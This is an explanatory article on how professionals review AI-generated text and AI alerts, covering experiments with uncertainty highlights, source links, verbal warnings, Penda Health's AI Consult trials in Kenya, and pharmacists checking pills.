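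AI text reads just as smoothly where it is wrong as where it is right. A human colleague who is unsure often leaves a question mark or an awkward sentence, and an experienced reviewer learns to look more closely there. Sarah Preum, who worked on the Dartmouth analysis, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Developers also tend to remove the errors that would alert a reader. When the Dutch hospital began testing, the software sometimes translated "hearing loss" as "no ears". The team corrected such mistakes before the study started, but any errors that survive this kind of testing are likely to look plausible.

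Omissions are even harder to notice. In one Dutch example, the AI wrote in its draft to a patient that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician advised waiting four weeks, named the test the sample was for, and explained that a high result might lead to further cultures. The draft reads like a complete answer, and nothing in it pointed to the missing information. To supply it, the clinician had to know what the test was for and think about what the patient needed, which is most of the work of writing a reply.

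Checking a claim can also take as long as writing it. A clinician has to look at the medication list to confirm that a patient takes a certain drug, whether writing the sentence or checking it in an AI draft, so the AI saves only the typing. The look-up may take longer when the claim is false, because the reviewer has to search until it is clear that no source supports it. Lawyers face this with invented citations, which look real until somebody tries to find the case.

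For this reason, time saved on drafting is a poor guide to time saved on the whole job. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that the AutoIND tool cut the time for a first draft of documents for a drug application by about 97%. Human experts still had to correct the terminology and check that nothing was missing. If a first draft normally takes 100 hours and its review takes 50, the AI draft would cut the total from 150 hours to 53, a saving of 65%. If the AI draft needed twice as much review, the total would be 103 hours and the saving 31%, which would still be worthwhile.

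Software development shows what can happen when AI increases output faster than a company adds reviewers. It is not regulated work, and a company may decide that nobody needs to read a change to its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so the company may have lost little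 by reading less. But He and colleagues say this is a coarse measure, and it would miss defects that nobody had found yet. In a profession where someone must sign each item, the same pressure would probably lead people to sign more quickly, which is harder to detect than a skipped review.

### Making people read or write first

If reviewers accept drafts too easily, the software could make them think before they see the AI's answer, a kind of interruption psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested this on 34 employees of a large company, who answered questions about personnel policy such as leave and travel. Each participant completed eight tasks, with the policy document available and an AI answer to edit. Four of the AI answers were correct, and four were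 plausible but unsupported by the document.

In half of their tasks, participants had an extra step. One group had to read the document before seeing the question and the AI's answer. Another had to write their own answer first, and could then keep it, take the AI's or combine the two. A third group saw highlights in the document. The researchers scored every final answer on six yes-or-no questions about its accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document.

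Answers averaged 5.77 when the AI text was correct and 4.34 when it was false. Neither reading first nor writing first significantly reduced this drop. According to the paper's introduction, the extra steps improved quality overall, but the test of that effect gave p = 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

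The participants were better at rejecting false text than the scores suggest. They used some of the AI's wording in about 92% of the tasks where it was correct, but in only 13% of those where it was false. The implied rejection rate of about 87% is the closest figure to a catch rate in the experiments described here, and it is higher than the 80% assumed for the pharmacist. But the conditions were favourable, because half of the AI answers were wrong, the instructions warned participants to verify them, and the relevant document averaged only about 555 words. A clinician checking mostly sound drafts against a long record would have less reason to suspect errors and more text to search.

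The false answers also always came on the same four questions, which may have been harder anyway. One asked how many days of maternity leave an employee gets, and the correct answer was that the document didn't say. Part of the drop in quality may therefore come from the questions rather than the AI.

Of the 34 participants, 12 used false AI text at least once. One of them, asked about hotels for personal travel, contradicted themselves by keeping the AI's false statement that the corporate card was fine and then adding the correct rule, which was to use a personal card. Another, in the group that wrote their own answers before seeing the AI's, first wrote that they did not have the information, but then abandoned that answer and adopted most of the AI's false one.

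Writing first has a more basic drawback for anyone who wants to save time, because the professional does the whole job and then also reviews a draft. One participant complained that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch. Reading first takes less time, but the reviewer must still read the entire source without knowing which sentences in the draft need a closer check.

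## Do highlights on doubtful passages help people review AI text?

Highlights on doubtful passages could show someone reviewing a finished draft which sentences to read most closely. They reduce errors only if they fall on real mistakes and the reviewer then works out what is wrong and corrects it. Both steps often fail in the experiments so far. Highlights still helped people catch more errors in several experiments, but the evidence that they save time is much weaker.

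### How software chooses what to highlight

Suppose an AI system drafts a letter with an instruction to take a blood thinner for three months, but the patient's record shows a six-month prescription. Software could find the mistake in several ways.

The method of choosing what to highlight that needs the least computation uses probabilities the language model already calculates. The model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated a word's uncertainty by taking the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities and subtracting it from 1. If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. The software can then highlight every word whose uncertainty is above a chosen threshold.

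A low probability doesn't always mean that a fact is doubtful. If "start", "begin" and "commence" would all fit, each gets a modest probability, and the software may highlight a harmless word. And if three months is the usual course for this drug, "three" may get a high probability and no highlight, although it is wrong for this patient. Such confident errors are the main weakness of the method. Suppliers also don't always release the probabilities. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had to use GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, for *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* because GPT-3.5 did not provide them. They also describe a programming study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code with a low probability.

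Another method is to generate several answers and compare their meaning, so that synonyms don't count as disagreement. If seven drafts of the letter give three months and three give six, the duration is doubtful. This method takes more computing, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. A simpler option is to ask the model for a confidence score. Villavicencio and colleagues did this for reasoning steps and whole answers, but they note that such scores often stay high when the answer is wrong.

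Developers can also train a second model on human corrections. XCOMET, for example, learned from translations in which people had marked the errors. Such a model can recognise common mistakes even if the first model gave them a high probability, but it may do badly on text unlike its training examples. Sarti and colleagues found that XCOMET scored biomedical translations no higher after professionals had edited them, although human assessors saw large improvements.

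The last method checks each claim against a source. The software splits the draft into phrases or claims, looks for the matching passage in the record and scores how well the two agree. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes older scores, which count shared words, from newer ones, which use neural networks to compare meaning. The older scores can be almost the same for a sentence and its negation. This method has the best chance of catching the wrong duration in the letter, because it doesn't depend on how confident the first model was. It can't catch a mistake in the record itself, and it may flag sound general advice that the record doesn't contain.

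All these methods start from the words in the draft, so they can't highlight an omission, such as a warning about ibuprofen left out of the letter. Software can reverse the comparison by listing the facts in the source and looking for each one in the draft. But this requires deciding which facts matter, since much of what a patient and doctor discuss doesn't belong in a letter. The reverse comparison also can't find facts missing from the source, such as something a police officer saw but nobody said aloud.

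### Links from claims to sources

A highlight gives the reviewer something extra to consider. A link from a claim to its supporting passage could instead shorten each check. In the pharmacy model, a full check saves time only if each check is shorter.

Linking each claim to its supporting passage could save reviewers a lot of time. In an invented example, a reviewer takes 20 seconds to find the right passage in a long record and 5 seconds to read it, so checking 20 claims takes 500 seconds. With a good link for every claim, it takes 100 seconds. If two of the links lead to passages that don't support the claim, and the reviewer spends another 40 seconds searching each time, the total is 180 seconds. The reviewer still reads the evidence for every claim, so the time saved comes from searching less.

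However, people don't always open the links. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave online workers AI answers to medical questions, with linked sources. Participants opened a link in about a third of the tasks, but said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of titles as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

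Other aids can also make people less likely to open links. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants opened links for about 56% of questions when the AI's answer had no marks of uncertainty, but for only 32% when each reasoning step had a score. With the scores, they also ran fewer web searches of their own.

A link shows only the passage the software chose. A reviewer who follows it may confirm that a doctor prescribed a drug in March and never see that another doctor stopped it in May. Links are probably most useful for checking what a draft contains, and the reviewer still needs another way to look for what it leaves out.

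### Professional translators

The QE4PE study by Sarti and colleagues is the most informative experiment here because it measured both errors and time while professionals did their usual kind of work. Of its 42 translators, six edited the texts beforehand to show where changes were needed, 24 did the main editing and 12 assessed the results. Half worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch.

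The 24 main editors corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, nearly 6,800 words in all. Each worked under one of four conditions, with three editors per condition in each language:

- no highlights
- highlights wherever at least two of the three earlier translators had made a change
- highlights from XCOMET
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty

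For the last condition, the researchers ran the text through the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the probability of each word varied. The highlights from human edits would not be available in normal work, because somebody would have to edit the text first, but they give an idea of what a very good tool might achieve.

Before producing the highlights, the researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a deleted negation or swapped numbers. Later, assessors marked the ordinary errors that remained in a random sample of 148 passages. The table gives major errors as an average per editor.

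| | No highlights | Human edits | XCOMET | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left, Italian | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Editors with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors than editors without them, a relative increase of around 40%. This gain is substantial if it is real, but each figure is based on six editors. One editor who caught four more errors than usual would raise a condition's total by about five percentage points.

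The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error, but editors still left 40% of them in place. The pharmacist in the earlier model missed only 5% of flagged errors, which now looks optimistic for text. For example, one English abstract reported no significant differences between groups, but the altered translation reported that there were some. Both automatic methods highlighted the passage in both languages. Three of the six editors without highlights corrected the error, compared with three of the six with XCOMET highlights and two of the six with uncertainty highlights. The altered sentence reads well, so an editor has to compare it with the English to find the problem, and the highlight doesn't show which word is missing.

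The perfect detection rate probably also overstates how well the model's own mistakes would be detected. People inserted these errors after the model had produced its translation, so the model would be likely to give them low probabilities. It would probably give higher probabilities to mistakes it had generated itself, making them harder to detect.

The results for ordinary errors are less encouraging. In Italian, editors with either kind of automatic highlight left more major errors than editors with none. In Dutch, editors did better with uncertainty highlights than with no highlights, but worse with XCOMET. Each group had three editors, so differences between the editors themselves could easily explain these results. Still, the results don't support the idea that the gain on planted errors extends to ordinary ones.

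Checking only the highlighted words would have been a bad idea with either automatic method, because it would have missed most of the places where a professional editor saw a need for improvement. Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with the changes made by editors who never saw them. Only 24% to 37% of the text those editors changed was highlighted, though some of their changes were surely matters of taste. The highlights were also imprecise, since these editors changed only 11% to 28% of the highlighted text.

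Several editors noticed this. One described the highlights as "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because some errors weren't highlighted.

The planted errors allow a rough test of whether XCOMET made editors more likely to overlook errors it didn't highlight. It missed three of the 13 in both languages. Editors who used it corrected about 36% of these, compared with 39% for editors without highlights, so there is little sign that they neglected unmarked text. However, one of the three was corrected by all six editors without highlights but by only half of those with XCOMET. The numbers are much too small to settle the question.

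No kind of highlight made editors consistently faster. Speed varied much more between individuals than between conditions. Sarti and colleagues also compared each editor's speed with the same editor's speed on a later set of texts without highlights. About two-thirds of the editors who had worked with highlights were slower with them on biomedical text, some taking twice as long. A similar share were faster with them on social media posts, some by a factor of three. The later set included only two biomedical documents, so the comparison is rough.

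Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in biomedical text often led editors to check terminology, whereas many highlights in social media posts marked awkward style that editors could fix at once. If so, highlights would slow reviewers down most in the kind of text that regulated professionals usually handle, though the extra time might be worthwhile if they corrected a wrong term.

The results for Italian are harder to interpret. According to the paper's discussion, highlights made Italian editors faster, but the coefficients in its statistical model of editing time are positive, which suggests that highlights slowed them down. The same highlighting methods also seem to have had opposite effects on how much Italian and Dutch editors changed. Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch editors with highlights changed about a third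 less.

Editors corrected more of the planted errors when they had highlights, but most said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. A buyer who surveyed users would therefore have learned little about whether the tool worked. The researchers selected documents in which XCOMET found between 3 and 20 errors, so the editors saw highlights more consistently than they might in ordinary work.

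### Marks on errors, omissions and correct text

Researchers from MIT and the consultancy Accenture tested highlights for omissions as well as errors. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that 140 Accenture research professionals used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries within 70 hours. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue text below the answer listed material from the prompt that the AI had left out, and purple marked text that matched terms in the prompt, internal databases and public information.

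One group saw no highlights, a second saw highlights for errors and omissions, and a third also saw the purple marks, which drew attention to text that was probably correct. The second group found more inaccuracies and omissions than the first without taking significantly longer. The third group also found more than the first but took longer, and reading the purple marks may have taken time without adding much. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports better accuracy without a significant increase in time.

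The size of the benefit is unclear because neither Stackpole nor Chakraborty reports how many errors people found or how many minutes they took. Chakraborty is also an executive at Accenture, which developed the tool. The blue list is a sensible way to address omissions, but it would not reveal a missing fact that the user's prompt never mentioned.

As in QE4PE, participants didn't notice much effect on themselves. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were more aware of the kinds of error to look for. Chakraborty takes this to mean that participants overestimated their ability to spot errors. The highlights may instead have helped them with this task, without their learning much that they could use in the next one.

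People may like marks on correct text even if those marks slow them down. In two experiments, Do and colleagues showed 208 IBM employees an answer marked in six styles. The styles marked either single terms or whole phrases, and they coloured everything, coloured only text with low scores, or combined colour with a number. Participants preferred a style that coloured every phrase on a scale from red for unsupported to green for supported.

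The evidence that colouring phrases makes checking easier is mixed. In the first experiment, participants rated the ease of checking on a seven-point scale at 4.7 with coloured phrases and 4.3 with plain text. In the second, the ratings were 5.0 and 4.8, which is not a reliable difference. Putting a number on every term lowered the rating to 3.6. Nobody measured how many errors the participants found or how long they took.

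The colours in these experiments were also more accurate than a real tool's would be. The researchers wrote the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a known correct answer in the second. A real tool would sometimes colour a wrong phrase green, and a reviewer might then be less likely to check it than if it had no colour. Participants trusted the AI more in nearly every marked version, even though about half of the first answer was wrong. That extra trust may be reasonable when the colours reveal the errors, but it would be dangerous if a tool coloured errors green.

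### When a second look is easy

Spatharioti and colleagues compared marking only doubtful items with marking everything. They asked 120 online workers to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose one SUV from each pair by comparing cargo space with length. One group saw a red highlight on any measurement with a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw green highlights on the rest, and a control group saw no highlights.

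The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third and last task. For that query, the model often produced wrong figures and assigned them low probabilities. On that task, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The improvement came mainly from people who searched again. In the two groups with colours, 31 participants began the last task by asking for the whole comparison, and 15 of them made a useful follow-up query. In the control group, 19 began the same way, almost none followed up, and all 19 chose the wrong car. So the colours made a considerable difference, although about half of the people who could have benefited from a second query didn't make one.

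The conditions were very favourable to highlighting. The low-probability passages contained real errors, and a second query took little effort and usually returned the correct figure. A lawyer may be able to look up a doubtful citation almost as easily, but a clinician who doubts a detail in a patient's history may have to telephone the patient, and would presumably follow up less often.

Highlights also recovered only part of the accuracy that people lost by relying on the AI. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people with an ordinary search engine answered the trap question correctly 93% of the time, compared with 47% for people with an AI search tool. The search engine group took about twice as long over each task. The two experiments used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 53% and 58% accuracy with highlights is well below 93%.

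According to the paper's abstract, the highlights improved accuracy "without affecting other outcomes", but the appendix shows that participants with highlights took longer on some tasks. Both groups that saw coloured highlights were significantly slower on the last task, as one would expect if they were checking. Participants who saw red and green highlights were also slower on the two easier tasks, where there was little to correct, while those who saw only red were not. Like the result for purple marks at Accenture, this is a reason to leave apparently sound text unmarked.

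### Warnings in words

An AI system can also express uncertainty in a sentence. Kim and colleagues asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four of them incorrectly. In some groups, half of the AI's answers began with a warning, either in the first person (e.g. "I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form (e.g. "It's not clear, but...").

| | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
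|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no warnings | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| First-person warnings | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| Impersonal warnings | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person warnings significantly improved accuracy, while impersonal ones had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People without AI did at least as well as any other group and finished sooner. For these questions, the warnings helped mostly by offsetting the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

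The researchers assigned warnings to answers at random, so the warnings gave no information about which answers were wrong. Among people shown first-person warnings, accuracy was about 76% on answers with a warning and 74% on answers without one. The warnings therefore seem to have helped by making people more cautious in general, rather than by directing them to errors. In daily work, putting warnings on half of all drafts when most drafts are correct would probably cause alert fatigue.

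Villavicencio and colleagues used similar questions and real uncertainty scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that highlights made no significant difference to accuracy or time. Their 192 participants, none of whom had medical jobs, were right about 66% of the time without highlights and between 62% and 65% of the time with them. Highlighting single words raised the share of answers on which participants agreed with the AI from 67% to 73%, although half of the AI's answers were wrong.

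One possible reason is that people took unmarked words as confirmed. The highlights came from word probabilities, so a confident error would have looked much like a correct statement. Scores for whole answers or reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. More detail about the AI's uncertainty did not help people find its mistakes.

### Does "no significant difference" mean equal time?

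Several of these experiments found that people caught more errors with highlights, with no significant difference in time. This doesn't establish that highlights add no time, because data that are compatible with no difference may also be compatible with a large one. To show that two ways of working take about the same time, researchers need to decide in advance how much extra time would matter, say 10%, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit.

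The experiment at Accenture had about 47 people per group. The standard deviation of their times could plausibly have been half the average, since they had 70 hours to finish. In that case, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 29% of the average. If highlights made the task take 15% longer, the experiment would usually find no significant difference in time. If times varied as much in QE4PE, a simple comparison between two groups of six editors would need a difference of about 90%. Sarti and colleagues used a more efficient analysis that took account of the text, but it couldn't make up for having so few editors.

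Kim and colleagues' result is more informative. Their experiment was large enough to detect that people with the AI took about 34 seconds longer per question than people without it, so it would probably have detected an extra delay of that size from the warnings, though it might have missed one of 10 seconds.

The averages also don't show where people spend the time. Participants who saw impersonal warnings spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with a warning than on answers without one. With first-person warnings, the difference was about 11 seconds and not significant. The total time added therefore depends heavily on the number of flags, as in the pharmacy model. If one answer in ten had a warning that added 23 seconds, the average would rise by little more than 2 seconds, which is too small for any of these experiments to detect or to matter to most employers. The automatic methods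 in QE4PE highlighted between 12% and 20% of the text, so an editor who stopped to consider every highlight would have stopped in almost every sentence.

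## What happens when AI checks a professional's own decisions?

A tool can check the professional's own decisions instead of marking doubtful passages in an AI draft. Researchers have tested such tools with clinicians in Kenya and pharmacists in the United States, measuring both quality and time. Ratings or accuracy improved in all three main experiments. The effect on time ranged from visits a quarter longer to decisions a second or two shorter.

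### AI Consult in Nairobi

The version of AI Consult that Penda Health tested in 2025 runs whenever a clinician moves out of one of five fields in the record: the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of problems for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. An earlier version ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

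Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians to have the tool and 49 to work without it. Physicians looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table's error rates with and without the tool are calculated from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat. Its last two columns group visits by the colour of the tool's final response in the relevant category, whether or not the clinician could see it.

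| | Reduction in errors | Error rate without tool | Error rate with tool | Error rate if left red | Error rate if left green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 28% | 19% | 33% | 15% |
| Investigations | 10% | 35% | 31% | 29% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% | 46% | 21% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% | 68% | 34% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14, which are large absolute gains. But about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error by the raters' standard.

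That standard is debatable, because when two physicians rated the same visit, their treatment scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time, and they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error at all. Such random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups rather than create them, so it is a poor explanation for the reduction. Fuller notes are a more plausible explanation, since by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

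OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten of the others worked for Penda. The raters didn't know that the study was about AI, which protects against bias in the ratings but not in the choice of what to analyse and emphasise.

The headline reductions, which come from the last seven weeks of the study, also depend on more than the software. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Responses were slow, red alerts did not always appear, and clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits in red as those without it. Penda then made the software faster and started a campaign in which a respected clinician at each clinic coached the others. It also tracked how often each clinician left a visit in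 red and showed them how they ranked. The share of visits left in red fell to about 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. A clinic that installed the same software without the campaign might well get a result closer to the first month's.

### What the extra minutes achieved

Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, about 26% longer than the 13.0 minutes for those without it. The gap was small in visits where the software ran only a few checks and grew with the number of checks, so clinicians probably spent much of the extra time responding to alerts. Penda also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, so that the alerts would come in time. This may explain some of the increase, since it could lengthen the recorded visit without lengthening the working day.

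If we take the medians at face value, the tool took about 48 minutes of clinician time for each visit that avoided a treatment error. In the pharmacy example, a full check with flags took a similar 50 minutes per error. The clinic's time per error avoided is actually lower, because the same minutes also reduced errors in diagnosis and history-taking. Most clinics would probably spend that much time to avoid a serious error, but a clinic with a long queue might not spend it on every gap in a patient's notes.

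Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. The same happened for treatment alone, so the improvement wasn't only from remembering to record vital signs. If the learning lasts, the time spent on alerts should fall too, but ten weeks is too short to tell.

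AI Consult left many errors unflagged. Physicians found a clinically meaningful error in a third of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was green. For investigations, errors were about as common under green as under red, so the colour did not help clinicians identify them. In one case from Penda's safety reports, a patient in the first three months of pregnancy received an unsuitable drug, and the tool did not suggest a safer one.

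A clinician who treated green as approval would therefore be taking a considerable risk. Clinicians showed little sign of doing so, although the evidence is indirect. It comes from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that rated far more visits than the physicians could. In visits where the software ran only a few checks, GPT-4.1 found treatment errors about as often with the tool as without it. If green ticks had made clinicians careless, errors in those visits would probably have been more common with the tool. The design probably helps, because clinicians must make each decision before the tool can check it.

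### The randomised trial

A second study, by a more independent team, followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

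The trial took place in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them three and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted.

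Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

The raw rates slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At the clinic in Zimmerman, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to do badly, comparing the groups within each clinic is fairer than comparing the totals. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain. Overall, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures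 per 1,000 patients to one more.

The records improved more clearly. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the quality of the records from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds ratio was 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for comprehensive notes. If 60% of diagnoses had been rated appropriate without the tool, for example, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean about 72% were rated appropriate with it.

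The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The distributions differed slightly (p = 0.031), so the researchers describe consultations with the tool as slightly longer, but they had not planned this comparison in advance. The p-value is also probably too small, because their test treated visits as independent even though each clinician saw dozens of patients and some clinicians are always slower than others. Even so, the confidence interval for the difference runs only from zero to one minute. This is better evidence of similar times than most of the experiments on highlighted text provide.

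The increase of more than three minutes in the earlier study may be due to a difference in how the two teams measured time. Another possible reason is that Penda had coached and ranked clinicians in the earlier study, whereas the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. Clinicians who think hard about an alert, order another test and rewrite the plan will take longer than those who acknowledge it and carry on. If that explains the difference, a tool may seem to add no time partly because people don't use it fully.

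### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the tool's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49% of them, mostly safe and appropriate in 42%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, in part in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. It must therefore have faulted at least half of the decisions to follow the advice in part, even if it faulted every decision to follow it fully or ignore it.

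The pharmacy model's 95% fix rate looks even more optimistic for alerts about a diagnosis or treatment plan than for text, because these alerts may call for several changes at once. Even a tool that gives good advice can lose most of its value if professionals don't act on it.

The panel may have been too harsh, because it saw only the patient's record. A clinician may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had refused an injection. In the earlier study, clinicians complained that the tool suggested drugs they couldn't get and marked injections red even when they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Alert fatigue may also have contributed.

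An alert can also give sound advice when the clinician hasn't made a mistake. For example, it may recommend recording a vital sign when the diagnosis is already correct. In the earlier study, physician raters found a meaningful error in 46% of the visits left in red for diagnosis. Flag precision is therefore much lower if we count only errors than if we count all reasonable suggestions, and suppliers will naturally prefer to quote the higher figure.

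### Why better records did not lead to a measurable benefit for patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be an extraordinary result for software that gives advice. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool cut both by 13%, as in the earlier study, treatment failure would fall from 2% to about 1.75%. Detecting that would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Even this assumption is generous, since many people stay ill after good care. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect an effect on deaths and hospital admissions, which affected 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it.

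Size may not be the whole explanation, because the notes can improve more than the care. Clinicians in the trial could copy the tool's suggestions into the notes. A physician who later reads a thorough treatment plan can't tell how much of it the clinician explained to the patient or how much the patient received.

The researchers also measured some decisions that leave less room for opinion, and these hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure slightly less often with the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. They used antimalarial drugs incorrectly about as often in both groups. Several of these comparisons were small (the one on fever had only 315 patients), so they could easily have missed a moderate change. Still, it is a little worrying that physicians judged treatment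 plans to be better with the tool when these counts of actual treatment showed no clear difference.

Prescribing showed one small sign of change. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost about 4 cents. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribed them less often.

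Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but far too short to see the effect of catching high blood pressure early. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. If some clinicians in the control group had used the tool that spring and learned from it, as the fall in red alerts suggests its users did, the two groups would have been more alike than the researchers intended.

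Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to good care. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic, didn't get it and went elsewhere, so better prescribing could make a clinic look worse on any outcome that counts further visits.

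This trial makes a large short-term benefit at Penda unlikely, but a modest one is still quite plausible. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably give better advice. It's less clear that more clinicians would follow that advice in full.

### Pharmacists comparing pills

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the pills in the vial match the label. Each vial is either right or wrong, so researchers can count errors without asking a panel for its opinion.

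*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 licensed US pharmacists did an online version of this task. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of a filled vial with a reference image of the correct drug, and accepted or rejected the vial. They did this 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. The AI was a neural network that identified the pill in the photograph. Half of the pharmacists saw a plain verdict, with a tick or a cross for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The others saw the same marks and a chart of 50 predictions, which showed how confident the AI was.

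The network normally identifies about 98.5% of pills correctly. The researchers chose images so that it was right only 79% of the time, because otherwise the pharmacists would have met too few AI errors to study. They also made 24% of the vials wrong. Pharmacists accepted or rejected the vials correctly at these rates:

| Situation | Vials per 100 | Unaided | Plain verdict | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
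| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All vials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The unaided pharmacists saw no verdict, so their figures depend only on whether the drug was right.

Pharmacists were most accurate overall with the plain verdict, but those who saw the AI's uncertainty caught more of the wrong drugs. Both results follow from the mix of vials, three in five of which held the right drug and received a correct AI verdict. Pharmacists with the plain verdict were almost perfect on those vials, while those who saw the uncertainty chart were more inclined to reject a vial whatever the AI advised.

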